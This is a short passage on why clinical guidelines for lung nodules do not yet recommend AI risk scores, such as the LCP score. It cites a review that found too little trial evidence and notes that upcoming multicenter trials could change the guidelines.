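Guidelines have been slower to include AI. Kim's review found none that recommended an AI score for nodules, because there was a lack of trials and little evidence that the scores improve care. The current American and British guidelines are older than the LCP score. Gupta and colleagues write that results from upcoming multicenter trials could lead guidelines to include newer risk tests.
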